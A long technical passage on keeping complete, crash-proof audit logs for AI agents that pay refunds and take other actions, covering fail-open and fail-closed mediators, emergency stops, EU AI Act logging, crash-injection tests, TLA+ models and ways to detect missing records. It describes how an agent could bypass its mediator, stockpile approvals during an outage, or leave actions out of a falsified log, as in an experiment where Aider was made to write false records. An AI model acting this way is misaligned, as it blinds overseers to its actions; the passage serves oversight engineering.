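| Edit a draft in a private workspace | Run, but don't publish | The mediator can discard the draft |
| Refund 450 dollars | Wait, then refuse | The customer loses little by waiting |
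| Move traffic off a failing server | Run, with a gap marker and an alert | Waiting may do more harm than a weaker record |
| Run an arbitrary shell command | Refuse | It could do any of the above |

Shaw's system sets whether to fail open or closed by role instead of by tool, so a support agent that both searches the catalog and pays refunds would need two roles for these actions to be handled differently. The system fails open by default, although its documentation recommends failing closed for any role whose rules the mediator enforces. If an operator overlooks the setting, the agent would pay refunds during an outage without a recorded decision.

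#### Gap markers

A gap marker preserves more evidence if the mediator writes it before the action. In Shaw's system, the client library writes the marker to a local file, flushes the file to disk, runs the call, and sends the marker to the central collector later. A marker that includes the full arguments serves most of the purposes of an intention record. But it doesn't show that anyone permitted the refund, and it disappears if the disk is lost before the log returns. Tracekit's gap records come later, so the signer can list the actions accurately only if they are stored somewhere else in the meantime.

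The agent must not be able to edit the file of markers, or it could erase the only evidence of what it did. The file should also be on a different disk from the log, since a full disk would otherwise block both. Each marker needs the action ID so that duplicates can be matched, because a log that was slow to respond may have recorded the action too. When the log returns, the mediator should add the markers to the end as new entries with their original times, because inserting them among older entries would break a hash chain.

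A marker can also show that the mediator skipped a check. If Shaw's mediator loses the cache that counts recent calls, it treats the counts as zero for roles that don't have to fail closed, and records the affected rules as "not evaluated". An agent limited to ten refunds an hour could exceed that limit during the outage, but an auditor could see which refunds weren't checked against it.

#### Reserved space and slower agents

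A full disk is the easiest outage to prepare for. Before it starts a call, the mediator can reserve enough space for both the intention record and the result record. If 64 calls can be in progress at once and a result record takes 2 kilobytes, 128 kilobytes is enough to record all their results. A larger reserve gives staff time to react. At 30 actions a second and two 2-kilobyte records per action, an hour of records takes 432 megabytes.

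If the log is slow but still working, the mediator can slow the agents down instead of dropping records. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes this for a commercial version of Open Policy Agent. By default, the software holds up to 500 megabytes of events in a memory buffer and makes the sender wait when the buffer is full. With 2-kilobyte events at 30 a second, the buffer would fill in about 2.4 hours, and a crash shortly before then would erase everything in it. An operator can choose a buffer on disk instead.

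Waiting also makes decisions stale. By the time the log is available again, staff may have paid the refund by hand, so the mediator should check the call again before it writes the intention record. Every wait needs a time limit, after which the call fails or goes to a person.

#### A second log

A second log is the most complete remedy, because the agent can keep working with full intention records. The two logs should share as little as possible, ideally using different software, storage providers and credentials. A small file service in another building may be more useful than a fourth copy of the same database.

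A second log complicates recovery and fencing. If a write to the first log times out, the mediator can't tell whether that log stored the record, so the same record may end up in both logs under one action ID. Recovery has to read both logs before treating a refund as having no intention record. Fencing also has to cover both logs. Otherwise, a replaced mediator could miss the new term number in the first log and keep writing to the second.

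### Why an emergency stop must not wait for the log

In an emergency stop, the mediator should stop the agent first and record the stop afterwards, with a marker on local disk in the meantime. If the stop needed a durable record before taking effect, a full disk could block it, and background processes and requests already sent would continue. The operator may even be stopping the agent because it is filling that disk. The write-ahead rule exists to prevent unrecorded effects, and a stop mostly prevents effects.

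An operator's stop order also has to be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the log. Shaw's system keeps its kill switches (settings that block an agent or a tool) in the same database as the evidence. When that database is down, a fail-closed role is safe because the client refuses every call. But under a fail-open role, the client runs any call that gets no answer, including calls from an agent that an operator stopped an hour earlier, unless it has its own copy of the switches.

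Revoking the mediator's key at the payment service or closing the network exit avoids this dependence. The operator can also give the agent a permit that expires after 30 seconds unless a small separate service renews it. The operator stops the agent by turning off the renewals, and the agent also stops if that service crashes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers part of this for high-risk systems. The people who oversee them must be able to interrupt them, through a stop button or something similar, so that they halt "in a safe state". For the agent that was changing a customer's insurance, a safe state would mean that one of the two policies is in force. The mediator could reach that state with the log down by using the conditional record for reinstating the old policy.

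### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to spotting risks or major changes to the system and to monitoring it in use. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organizations that use them. Zhao gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays refunds for a shop may well not be high-risk.

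None of the three articles, as adopted in 2024, mentions crashes, durability or completeness. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which a regulator could interpret as covering crashes, but the article gives no test for this. The duty to keep logs applies to logs the system has generated, so it doesn't clearly cover a record that a crash prevented. Article 15 comes closest because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, but it doesn't apply this to logs specifically.

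A missing hour of records can still matter to an auditor. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment. The agent's log shows no approval for one email, and the company lost the approval server's records for that hour during a storage migration. The auditor can't confirm or reject the claim for that email, even though the other records survive.

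### What the IETF drafts propose

More detailed rules may come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Several people have submitted drafts on audit records for agents, but these are individual proposals that operators have no duty to follow.

The August 2026 draft of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) comes close to the write-ahead rule. It requires high-risk systems to record the authorization before any action that changes outside state or moves money. This implies failing closed, because the system may not act if it can't write the record. For most actions in other systems, the record may come before, during or after the action. If a crash prevents a record, the agent must add a recovery record when it resumes. The recovery record shows that something may be missing, but it can't list the unrecorded actions.

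To protect privacy, Sharif's format also logs a hash of a tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. A refund's amount and order number would therefore have to be stored in a second system. A fail-closed mediator could act only when both systems were working, and recovery would need both to resend the request.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) requires every record to state whether the component that produced it also enforces the decision, so that an auditor knows how much a recorded refusal proves. Its "fail-closed plane" and "advisory deployment" correspond roughly to enforced and cooperative mediation.

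The same draft proposes that the action use up a one-time value created with the decision. If the payment service requires this value, the agent can't pay a refund without a decision. The value also needs an expiry time, or an agent could collect approvals while the mediator is working and use them hours into an outage. The draft also has a rule that the system must write a record when it enters any state that someone may later need to know about. Applied to an outage, this means writing a local marker when the log becomes unavailable, even if no agent acts. An auditor can then tell whether an hour without records had no agent actions or the log was unavailable.

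The sources disagree most clearly about failing open. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) requires components that enforce decisions on high-risk actions to fail closed whenever they are uncertain. But according to Shaw, a draft by Liu and Ni recommends that hooks that only observe an agent should generally fail open. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) includes a form of evidence called "unsigned_gap" for periods when the signing component is down.

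The first two positions are compatible if observing and enforcing are separate jobs. An observing hook can't prevent a bad refund, so stopping the agent when the hook fails protects only the extra evidence. The positions conflict when the hook writes the only intention record, because an operator who follows the advice for observers would then have unrecorded effects whenever the hook failed. Whether the agent should stop when a component fails therefore depends on whether an action would still have a durable intention record without that component.

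## Testing the guarantee by injecting failures

A mediator's recovery code runs only after a failure, so its bugs can stay hidden for years in ordinary use. Suppose an action takes two seconds, including 5 milliseconds between paying the 450-dollar refund and writing its result record. A crash at a random moment in that action has a 1 in 400 chance of landing in the gap, so a tester would need about 1,200 random crashes for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. By crashing the mediator there on purpose, the tester can hit the gap in one run.

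### Crashing between every two steps

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends injecting crashes at five points for each outside effect, from just before the request leaves to just after the result is durable. A mediator that first writes an intention record needs two more crash points.

| Crash point | What the log should hold | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| After saving the model's reply, before writing the intention record | The reply only | None |
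| While flushing the intention record | The intention record, or an incomplete entry that recovery removes | None |
| After the flush, before the request leaves | Intention record | None |
| After the request leaves, before the payment | Intention record | None yet, perhaps one later |
| After the payment, before the reply arrives | Intention record | One |
| After the reply arrives, before the result record is durable | Intention record | One |
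| After the result record is durable | Intention record and result record | One |

Recovery code can also do damage, for example by resending an uncertain request, and Jarmak argues that it needs the same tests as everything else. The tester therefore crashes the mediator a second time during each recovery. The recovery procedure has five steps and therefore six crash points, so there are up to 7 × 6 = 42 runs with two crashes, plus the seven runs with one.

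The test program should pause the mediator at a named point in the code, kill it there, and check its exit status to confirm that the kill worked. If the mediator finished the step first, the run is invalid and doesn't count as a pass. Using a timer to trigger the crash is unreliable because a small change in speed can move the crash into a different step.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead gives each wrapped call a 20 percent chance of a fault. This is reasonable for measuring how an agent copes in general, but it doesn't ensure that a fault lands in a particular gap. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector also retries a failed call up to three times, with a chance of success that rises from 30 to 70 percent. These retries would resolve about 90 percent of the faults before they reached the agent's own recovery code.

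Some planned faults never fire. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault fired in only 71 and 74 percent of their trials, because each needed the agent to call a particular tool. Counting the trials where no fault fired as successful recoveries would inflate the score. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) writes every fault that fires to a separate record, which would let a tester exclude runs without one. The tests should also replay saved model replies, as Xu's did, so that two runs differ only in the fault.

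Jarmak adds faults in which nothing crashes but two components get out of sync, such as a reply that arrives after the retry has started, or a process that keeps working after losing its lease. Other bugs appear only after repeated crashes or a software update, so a tester should also crash the same mediator several times in a row and restart it with a newer version while a refund is in doubt.

### Comparing the log with an outside account

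A tester can't find missing entries from the log alone, so the test needs a separate record that the mediator did not write. For example, a simulated payment service can keep its own table of payments. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) similarly judges its runs from the target system's stored state and a trace of the test, and ignores the agent's final message.

1. Stop the mediator, and wait until every delayed request has arrived or expired.
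2. For each payment, find an intention record with the same action ID, amount and recipient. A payment without one breaks the intention guarantee.
3. For each intention record, find the call that the agent made. A record without a call, or a second record for the same call, breaks the no-false-records guarantee.
4. Compare each result record with the payment table. A wrong outcome, or one still missing after recovery has finished, breaks the outcome guarantee.
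5. Count the payments for each action, because a complete log can still describe a customer who received 900 dollars.

The comparison should match entries by ID, not by time or amount. A test that looks only for missing entries can easily leave out the fourth step. Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases and similar systems, found that the workflow platform Orkes Conductor could mark accepted workflows as completed without ever running them. Orkes has since fixed this.

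The mediator must not be able to read the payment table during recovery unless the real service would offer the same lookup. Otherwise the test program gives the mediator information that the real service would not, and the mediator passes the test even though it would fail in use.

### Why killing a process does not test power loss

These crashes, like Janus's 72 hours of kills, leave the operating system's cache intact, so a mediator that never calls fsync can pass any number of such tests.

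A tester can simulate power loss in software. *When Amnesia Strikes*, by Ramos, Azevedo and colleagues, presents LazyFS, a tool that imitates a file system and can lose or tear chosen writes. Jepsen's documentation suggests killing the database first and then telling LazyFS to discard everything the database had written but not flushed. If this erases the intention record for a refund the mediator had already sent, the mediator acted too early. Because the tester chooses which write to tear, a developer can repeat the same failure while looking for its cause.

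LazyFS doesn't show whether the physical drive carries out a flush command. Resetting a virtual machine has the same weakness, since the host computer stays on and its drive keeps power. Only a real power cut tests the drive, as with the diskchecker.pl script described earlier. It makes sense to run the simulated test after every software change and the power-cut test for each drive model and each new storage setting.

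### Checking every crash order in a small model

Tests of running code cover only the orders of events that the tester arranges. A *model checker* can try every possible order on a simplified description of the system. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses TLA+, a language that describes a system as variables and the steps that change them. A program called TLC explores every state the steps can reach and checks that stated rules, or *invariants*, hold in each one.

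One refund fits in a few lines:

```
WriteIntent == up /\ ~intent /\ intent' = TRUE
Send        == up /\ intent /\ ~result /\ ~sent
               /\ sent' = TRUE /\ net' = net + 1
Pay         == net > 0 /\ net' = net - 1 /\ paid' = paid + 1
Lose        == net > 0 /\ net' = net - 1
WriteResult == up /\ sent /\ paid > 0 /\ ~result /\ result' = TRUE
Crash       == up /\ crashes < 2 /\ crashes' = crashes + 1
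               /\ up' = FALSE /\ sent' = FALSE
Restart     == ~up /\ up' = TRUE

Recorded == paid > 0 => intent
PaidOnce == paid <= 1
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `~` means "not", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. Every variable except `up` starts at zero or false. Full TLA+ must also state which variables each step leaves unchanged. The variable `net` counts requests on the network, and `sent` tracks, in memory that a crash erases, whether the mediator has sent one. Cheng and colleagues also use a counter to limit crashes, because the search might never end without one.

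`Recorded` holds in every reachable state, so no order of two crashes produces an unrecorded refund. `PaidOnce` fails after the seven steps WriteIntent, Send, Crash, Restart, Send, Pay, Pay. Adding the condition `paid = 0` to `Send`, so that the mediator checks for a payment first, leaves the same seven steps possible because the mediator sends both requests before either payment happens. This is the late refund from the discussion of recovery, and TLC would find it even if nobody had thought of it. Changing `Pay` to set `paid' = 1`, as an idempotency key would, removes the failure.

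The model can also show what happens if the log confirms a record before flushing it. If `Crash` sets `intent` back to false, `Recorded` fails in four steps: WriteIntent, Send, Pay, Crash.

Two refunds of four steps each can interleave in 70 orders. Each order has nine places to crash, so there are 630 combinations even with only one crash. TLC avoids most of the repetition by storing each state once. Without crashes, the two refunds have only 5 × 5 = 25 states.

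Cheng and colleagues had AI agents write small models of 48 existing systems and found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking. The median sequence leading to a bug had nine steps. Checking a system took a median of 3.69 hours and cost $57, so expense is no longer a good reason to skip this step.

#### What the model leaves out

TLC's result is certain only for two crashes, but a proof can cover any number. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents use failures found by TLC to correct a draft proof, and a separate proof checker must accept the final version.

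Both methods depend on the model's assumptions. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that a restart preserves exactly the transactions that committed before the stop, but it assumes that each transaction is atomic. The refund model likewise assumes that `WriteIntent` is a single durable step. A torn write or a drive that ignores flushes breaks the real system, but the model doesn't include these failures.

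The code may also differ from the model. Cheng and colleagues record what the running code does and check that the model allows each recorded sequence. A model that allows everything would pass this check, so they also check the model against its invariants. *AgentRFC* (2026) instead takes each failure that TLC finds in the model and replays it against the live software.

The operator should write the main invariant by hand. When the agents studied MongoDB, a database that can be set to confirm entries held only in memory, they took this as a deliberate choice and wrote a weaker invariant to match. That was correct for MongoDB, but agents that reasoned the same way about a mediator could mistake a missing flush for intended behavior and write an invariant that allows it.

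### Shaw's test of a decision service

Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* applies an outside checker to Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost adds each decision to the customer's hash chain in PostgreSQL and waits for a durable commit before it answers. If it can't commit, it returns an error instead of a decision.

Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

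| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | Every decision a client received is in the chain exactly once, with the same outcome |
| Single record | No request has more than one decision record |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent |
| Chain intact | No sequence number is missing or repeated, and every hash matches |
| Fail mode honored | A fail-closed call runs only after a recorded approval, and an observing fail-open call leaves a decision record or a gap marker |

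The main test covered the first four. A load generator sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, half from a fail-closed role and half from a role that only observes and fails open. Shaw usually started the fault at 20 seconds and ended it at 40. He tested 13 kinds of fault and a control with no fault, running each five times, for 70 runs in total.

The generator gave every request its own ID and noted the answer it received. After each run, Shaw killed the service so that nothing more could commit, and the checker compared the generator's notes with the chain. Of the 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and all of those decisions were in the chain. The checker found no duplicate or phantom records, and every chain passed three integrity checks.

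| Faults | Decisions received | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Decision after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database stopped, killed or frozen | 25,218 | 8,163 | 36 | 31 | 595 |
| Network cut, then restored or reset | 17,047 | 5,143 | 88 | 47 | 371 |
| Database slowed by 50 or 250 ms each way | 17,137 | 4,829 | 312 | 205 | 567 |
| Storage for records full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
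| Decision service killed three times a run | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Policy engine killed or frozen | 16,716 | 5,562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cache killed or frozen | 18,997 | 3,281 | 0 | 0 | 2,182 |
| Total | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

#### Recorded decisions that nobody used

The number of recorded but unanswered decisions depended heavily on how a fault ended. When Shaw cut the network and then restored it, the delayed transactions went through, and 45 of the 49 unanswered requests had a record. When Shaw reset the connections instead, the database abandoned most of those transactions, and only 2 of the 39 unanswered requests had a record.

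Late answers were much more common, at 3.6 percent of all decisions. Nearly half came from the cache faults, because the service waited a second for each cache operation before giving up. Because some decisions are late or unanswered, an auditor has to read the chain as a list of decisions, not executed actions.

Shaw tested the fifth property through the real client library, with 17,810 calls over 20 runs. Some runs had no fault, and in the others Shaw killed the database, the decision service or the cache. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval. The library ran 168 fail-open calls with a gap marker, including the 65 calls recorded twice, all in runs where Shaw killed the cache. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request, so that the service can refuse to record a decision after it has passed, and linking each gap marker to the abandoned decision. The tested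 version included neither change.

One refused request also had a record, which points to a bug that the runs never triggered. The database committed an approval just before it crashed, and the service returned an error because it lost the connection before receiving confirmation. Shaw concludes from the code that a retry would have created a second record for the same call, because the service completes its idempotency record in a separate transaction. The load generator never resent requests, so the main test was unlikely to expose the bug. Committing the approval and completing the idempotency record in one transaction would fix it.

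### Showing that the checker can fail

A checker that finds no errors may itself be broken. In October 2026, Jepsen fixed a major safety bug in part of its widely used checking software, and also fixed a process-killing function that did not work. A test that relied on that function could have passed because no process was actually killed.

The remedy is a *positive control*, a version with a known flaw that the checker has to detect. Shaw used the test described earlier, which killed the database with asynchronous commit on. The checker found lost decisions in all five runs, seven in total, although every chain still passed verification. Clients had received all seven decisions between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it.

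With durable commits, the same kill lost nothing in five runs. If the setting made no difference, the chance of all five runs with losses falling in the asynchronous group would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the checker works and that the guarantee depends on the flush as well as the order of the steps.

The control tested only the check for missing answers. To test the others, someone could write one decision twice, add a record with an invented ID, change an entry in the middle of a chain, and use a client that ignores refusals. Jarmak also recommends a control for recovery, a version that restarts every task from the beginning. This version should repeat the refund after any crash that follows the payment. If it doesn't, the test program may be blocking the second payment or killing the mediator at the wrong point.

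A flawed control can also pass by chance. *losing data is harder than i expected* (2025) tested database clusters with asynchronous replication and found that between 23 and 75 percent of runs lost data, depending on the hardware. At a rate of 23 percent, five runs would all show no loss 27 percent of the time, and a tester would need 12 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a loss. A tester should therefore make sure that the control fails reliably before trusting a clean result from the real system.

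### What zero failures can support

The *rule of three* is the usual way to estimate a failure rate after a test with no failures. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so the data rule out failure rates above 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For Shaw's 125,112 decisions, that upper limit is about 0.000024, or one lost decision in 42,000.

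Shaw warns against using that figure, because the decisions were not independent trials. Most had no chance of being lost, since they were written to disk long before or after a fault. In the control, every loss came within a tenth of a second of the kill. At 30 requests a second, that is about three requests out of more than 2,200 in the whole run. Sending more requests at times far from a fault would improve the estimate without further testing the guarantee.

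The fault is a better unit for measuring loss. Most kinds of fault occurred five times. Five runs without a loss rule out only loss rates above 45 percent per fault, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take 299 such runs with the same kind of fault. Even then, the result would apply only if the timing and conditions of the runs resembled those of real failures.

The ordering argument supports the guarantee more strongly than these counts do. The service builds its answer only after the commit, so a decision could be lost only if the code had a fault or the commit wasn't durable. The runs mainly check for such faults, and finding none across 13 kinds of failure is useful evidence even without a precise rate.

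The tests used only one laptop, injected one fault at a time and did not include power loss. The full-storage test filled only the space for the records and left PostgreSQL's write-ahead log on a disk with free space. The main test included no refusals by an enforcing policy. Shaw built both the service and the checker, so the same misunderstanding could affect both. A second script recalculates the counts from the saved client notes, but the published data do not include the chains, so someone else would have to rerun the experiment to check them.

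### What the guarantee cost

At 20 decisions a second, the server spent an average of 28.6 milliseconds on each decision, 12.9 of them (45 percent) on writing the record. Over five repetitions, the sustainable rate for one customer ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second, with a median of 58.5, so the limit is uncertain even on this laptop.

Each new record holds the lock on the customer's chain for about 13 milliseconds. Waiting for the flush takes only about 2.5 milliseconds of that. Shaw estimates that four trips between the service and the database take another 4.5, and suspects that most of the rest goes to preparing and hashing the entry. On this machine, giving up durability through asynchronous commit raised the sustainable rate only to 59.6 decisions a second, an increase well within the noise.

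A distant database slows decisions far more. With a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, clients received 1.09 decisions a second, and with 250 milliseconds they received 0.12. Customers don't share a lock, so four of them, each with a separate copy of the service, completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. For a single busy customer, Shaw suggests doing all the locked work in one database call, to make one trip instead of four, but has not measured the gain.

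## Finding missing records in a running system

A mediator that passes every crash test can still lose records later because of a software update, a changed setting or an untested fault. In ordinary use, an operator may have only the log, without the separate table of payments that a tester compares it with. Many agent logs include a hash chain, which reveals only some missing entries.

### What a five-entry chain can reveal

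Suppose the log holds intention records for five refunds. Each record stores the previous record's hash, and its own hash covers its contents and that hash, so *h*ᵢ = *H*(contentsᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

| Entry | Refund | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 dollars | None |
| 2 | 60 dollars | *h*₁ |
| 3 | 450 dollars | *h*₂ |
| 4 | 35 dollars | *h*₃ |
| 5 | 80 dollars | *h*₄ |

If entry 3 disappears, the gap is detectable because entry 4 still contains *h*₃, which doesn't match *h*₂, the hash of entry 2, now the entry before it.

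If a crash erases entries 4 and 5, the first three entries still match, and none of them refers to a later entry. After the restart, the mediator links its next record to *h*₃ and numbers it 4, so the log soon looks normal again.

If the agent's script pays a sixth refund without going through the mediator, the chain gets no entry for it, so every link is still correct.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted an entry at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, including the last two. A plain hash chain revealed the change at every position except the last. When they also reduced each batch of 100 entries to a single hash, the check caught all ten changes, because the last batch's hash covered the final entry. They note that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, detecting the loss still requires a copy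 kept elsewhere.

Even a gap in the middle is detectable only if nobody rebuilds the chain. Someone who controls the log can delete entry 3, link entry 4 to *h*₂ and recalculate the later hashes. Signatures prevent this unless that person has the mediator's signing key.

### Why one party's records cannot prove completeness

Zhao proves that stronger cryptography on the same entries can't reveal missing records. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them.

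An auditor wants to check the claim that every refund had an approval. A sound rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true, "contradicted" only if it is false, and "undecidable" otherwise.

- In the first, the agent pays refunds *a* and *b*, both approved, and logs both.
- In the second, it also pays refund *c* without approval and leaves it out of the log.

The auditor sees the same log in both histories, so the rule must give the same answer for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the answer must be "undecidable". The signatures are also the same, because the agent's team computed them from the same entries. A *checkpoint*, a copy of the log's latest hash that another party holds, is the same too. It can reveal that an entry it covers was later removed, but not that an action was never recorded.

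The argument is much like the earlier one about two crashes that leave the same log. It applies whenever a violation could have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads.

The claim that the agent paid no refund without approval is easier to disprove than to support. A single refund disproves it if the payment service's records show that the agent paid it and a complete approval log has no approval for it. Supporting the claim takes evidence that would have revealed any unapproved refund. An independent record of every refund is one source of such evidence, but only if no refund can bypass the party that writes the record.

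In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or someone else may have sent the email from that account. The auditor can't tell which happened without another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

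### Numbers, heartbeats and receipts

*Sequence numbers* reveal an entry missing from the middle of the log, even without hashes. If the log assigns the numbers, they don't reveal the loss of the newest entries, because the restarted mediator will reuse those entries' numbers. They work better if the caller numbers its requests and keeps its counter through the crash. If call 51 arrives and the newest entry is for call 48, the entries for calls 49 and 50 are missing. The mediator must also log the calls it refuses, or they will look like lost entries.

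A *heartbeat* is an entry that the mediator writes at regular intervals, even when no agent is acting. If it writes one every ten seconds and a separate program raises an alarm after thirty seconds without one, staff can quickly tell a quiet hour from a broken log. Heartbeats need to take the same path as ordinary records, because if another process writes them straight to the log, they can keep appearing while refund records sit in a stuck queue.

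Heartbeats often miss small losses. If the system writes a heartbeat every ten seconds and a crash erases the last 0.6 seconds of the log, there is only a 6 percent chance that a heartbeat was among the lost entries. Heartbeats also miss a fault that drops only refund records.

Comparing the log with *receipts* held by the caller, like the signed ones in Beshane's prototype, reveals even the newest missing entry, as long as its receipt survives. Receipts on the mediator's disk may disappear along with the log, and a call that bypasses the mediator has no receipt.

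| Method | Gap in the middle | Newest entries lost | Action never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Found, unless someone rebuilds the chain | Missed | Missed |
| Numbers assigned by the log | Found, unless someone renumbers the entries | Missed | Missed |
| Numbers assigned by the caller | Found | Found when the next call arrives | Found only if the caller numbered it |
| Heartbeats | Found if heartbeats are missing too | Usually missed if the gap is short | Missed |
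| Receipts held by the caller | Found | Found, if the receipts survive | Missed |
| Latest hash held by an outsider | Found | Found up to the last hash lodged | Missed |
| The target's own log | Found for effects | Found for effects | Found, if the target recorded it |

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

An operator can regularly send the log's latest hash and its entry number to a party that can't change the log and has no reason to help hide a loss. If that party holds *h*₅ for entry 5 and the log later ends at entry 3, comparing the two shows that entries are missing. If the last hash sent was *h*₃, the comparison can't detect the loss of entries 4 and 5. The restarted mediator should make this comparison before accepting new calls, so that it doesn't add entries to a shortened log.

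Bindschaedler and colleagues put one hash per batch on a public blockchain and calculated how batch size affects cost. They measured the computation needed to record one hash on a test network, then calculated costs from assumed fees. The cheaper network in the table is a "layer 2", which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum.

| Log entries per lodged hash | Exposed period at one entry a second | Ethereum, per 100,000 entries | Layer 2, per 100,000 entries |
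|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Batches should also have a time limit. If an agent makes one refund an hour, a batch of 100 entries would stay open for more than four days.

Bindschaedler and colleagues see a blockchain as worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. For internal checks, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public transparency log, which may be simpler and cheaper.

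Lodged hashes protect older entries well but protect poorly against the losses crashes usually cause. In Shaw's control with asynchronous commit, every lost decision came within a tenth of a second of the kill. If a hash were lodged every ten seconds, the chance of one landing in that tenth of a second would be only about 1 percent. Flushing each record before acting protects better against these losses.

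An operator could also hide recent entries by delaying the next hash, so someone has to watch for late hashes. Recovering lost records requires a copy, because the hash can't restore their contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder never receives actions that bypass it. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had altered the gateway, though a leaked key could still defeat the check.

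### Tracing two refunds out of 1,000

Comparing the log with the target's own records can reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose the payment service lists 1,000 refunds for a day and the mediator's log holds 998 result records marked "paid". More than two refunds may need attention, because the totals would be the same if five refunds had no result record and three result records were for refunds that never happened.

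The operator therefore has to wait until delayed requests have arrived or expired, then match individual refunds by ID, amount and recipient, as a tester does. The mediator keeps running in the meantime, so the operator should define the day by the payment service's clock and include log entries from shortly before and after that day. A refund requested at 23:59:59 may go through the next day.

Here, all 998 result records match, leaving two payments, one of 450 dollars and one of 80.

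The 450-dollar refund payment has the action ID a-1043. The log contains an intention record with that ID but no result record, so the mediator probably crashed after the payment but before writing the result. The operator adds a late result record that lists the payment service as its source.

The 80-dollar payment has no action ID, and no intention record matches its order number. The log therefore has intention records for 999 of the 1,000 refunds. Nian and colleagues call this share the *action coverage rate*, here 99.9 percent.

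To find out where the 80-dollar refund came from, the operator can start with the login or key that the payment service recorded for it.

| What the operator finds | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member's login | Someone paid the refund by hand | Confirm it with them and exclude it from the agent's total |
| A key that the mediator doesn't use | A script or another program bypassed the mediator | Revoke the key and look for other payments made with it |
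| The mediator's key, and a receipt for an entry that is now missing | The log lost the record | Check the storage settings and any recent failover |
| The mediator's key, and no sign of an entry | The mediator acted without a record, or someone copied its key | Replace the key and inspect the code that sends requests |

This works only if each program and person has a separate login or key. If they all share one, the operator can't rule out any of the three explanations given for the fourth email. A crash may be deliberate, so the operator needs evidence from outside the system to explain a gap near one.

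The comparison can also find intention records with no payment, which may mean a customer is still waiting for money. Running it at least daily helps the operator find these records before their idempotency keys expire.

The payment service's list won't show a call that the mediator refused, a file the agent read, or a refund paid through another provider that the operator forgot to check. The list must come from the service's own records, because one built from the mediator's log would have the same gaps as the log.

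### Creating a second record when the target keeps none

A payment service keeps transaction records, but a shell or a local folder may keep no useful history, in which case the operator has to create the second record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agent frameworks already record and tested a second record of this kind.

None of the 16 frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had only an append-only log that the framework wrote, and the other 13 lacked even that. A language model judged this from the source code, quoting the file and line each time, and a model from another company also found no such record. People checked the first model's judgments on other questions, but not on this one.

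Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to Aider, a coding agent, and made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left a reply from the model out of the record, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The researchers also found omissions they hadn't caused. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with the model GPT-5.5. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the original reply nor the refusal. It also omits both when it rejects a call's arguments. The refused calls never ran, so they had no effects to record. But an auditor reading the record couldn't see what the model had tried to do, or that anything was missing.

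#### The outside ledger

The second record, a ledger kept outside the harness, held every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Dai and colleagues compared it with the harness's own record. Text found only in the ledger suggested an omission, and text found only in the harness's record suggested that something had been invented or changed.

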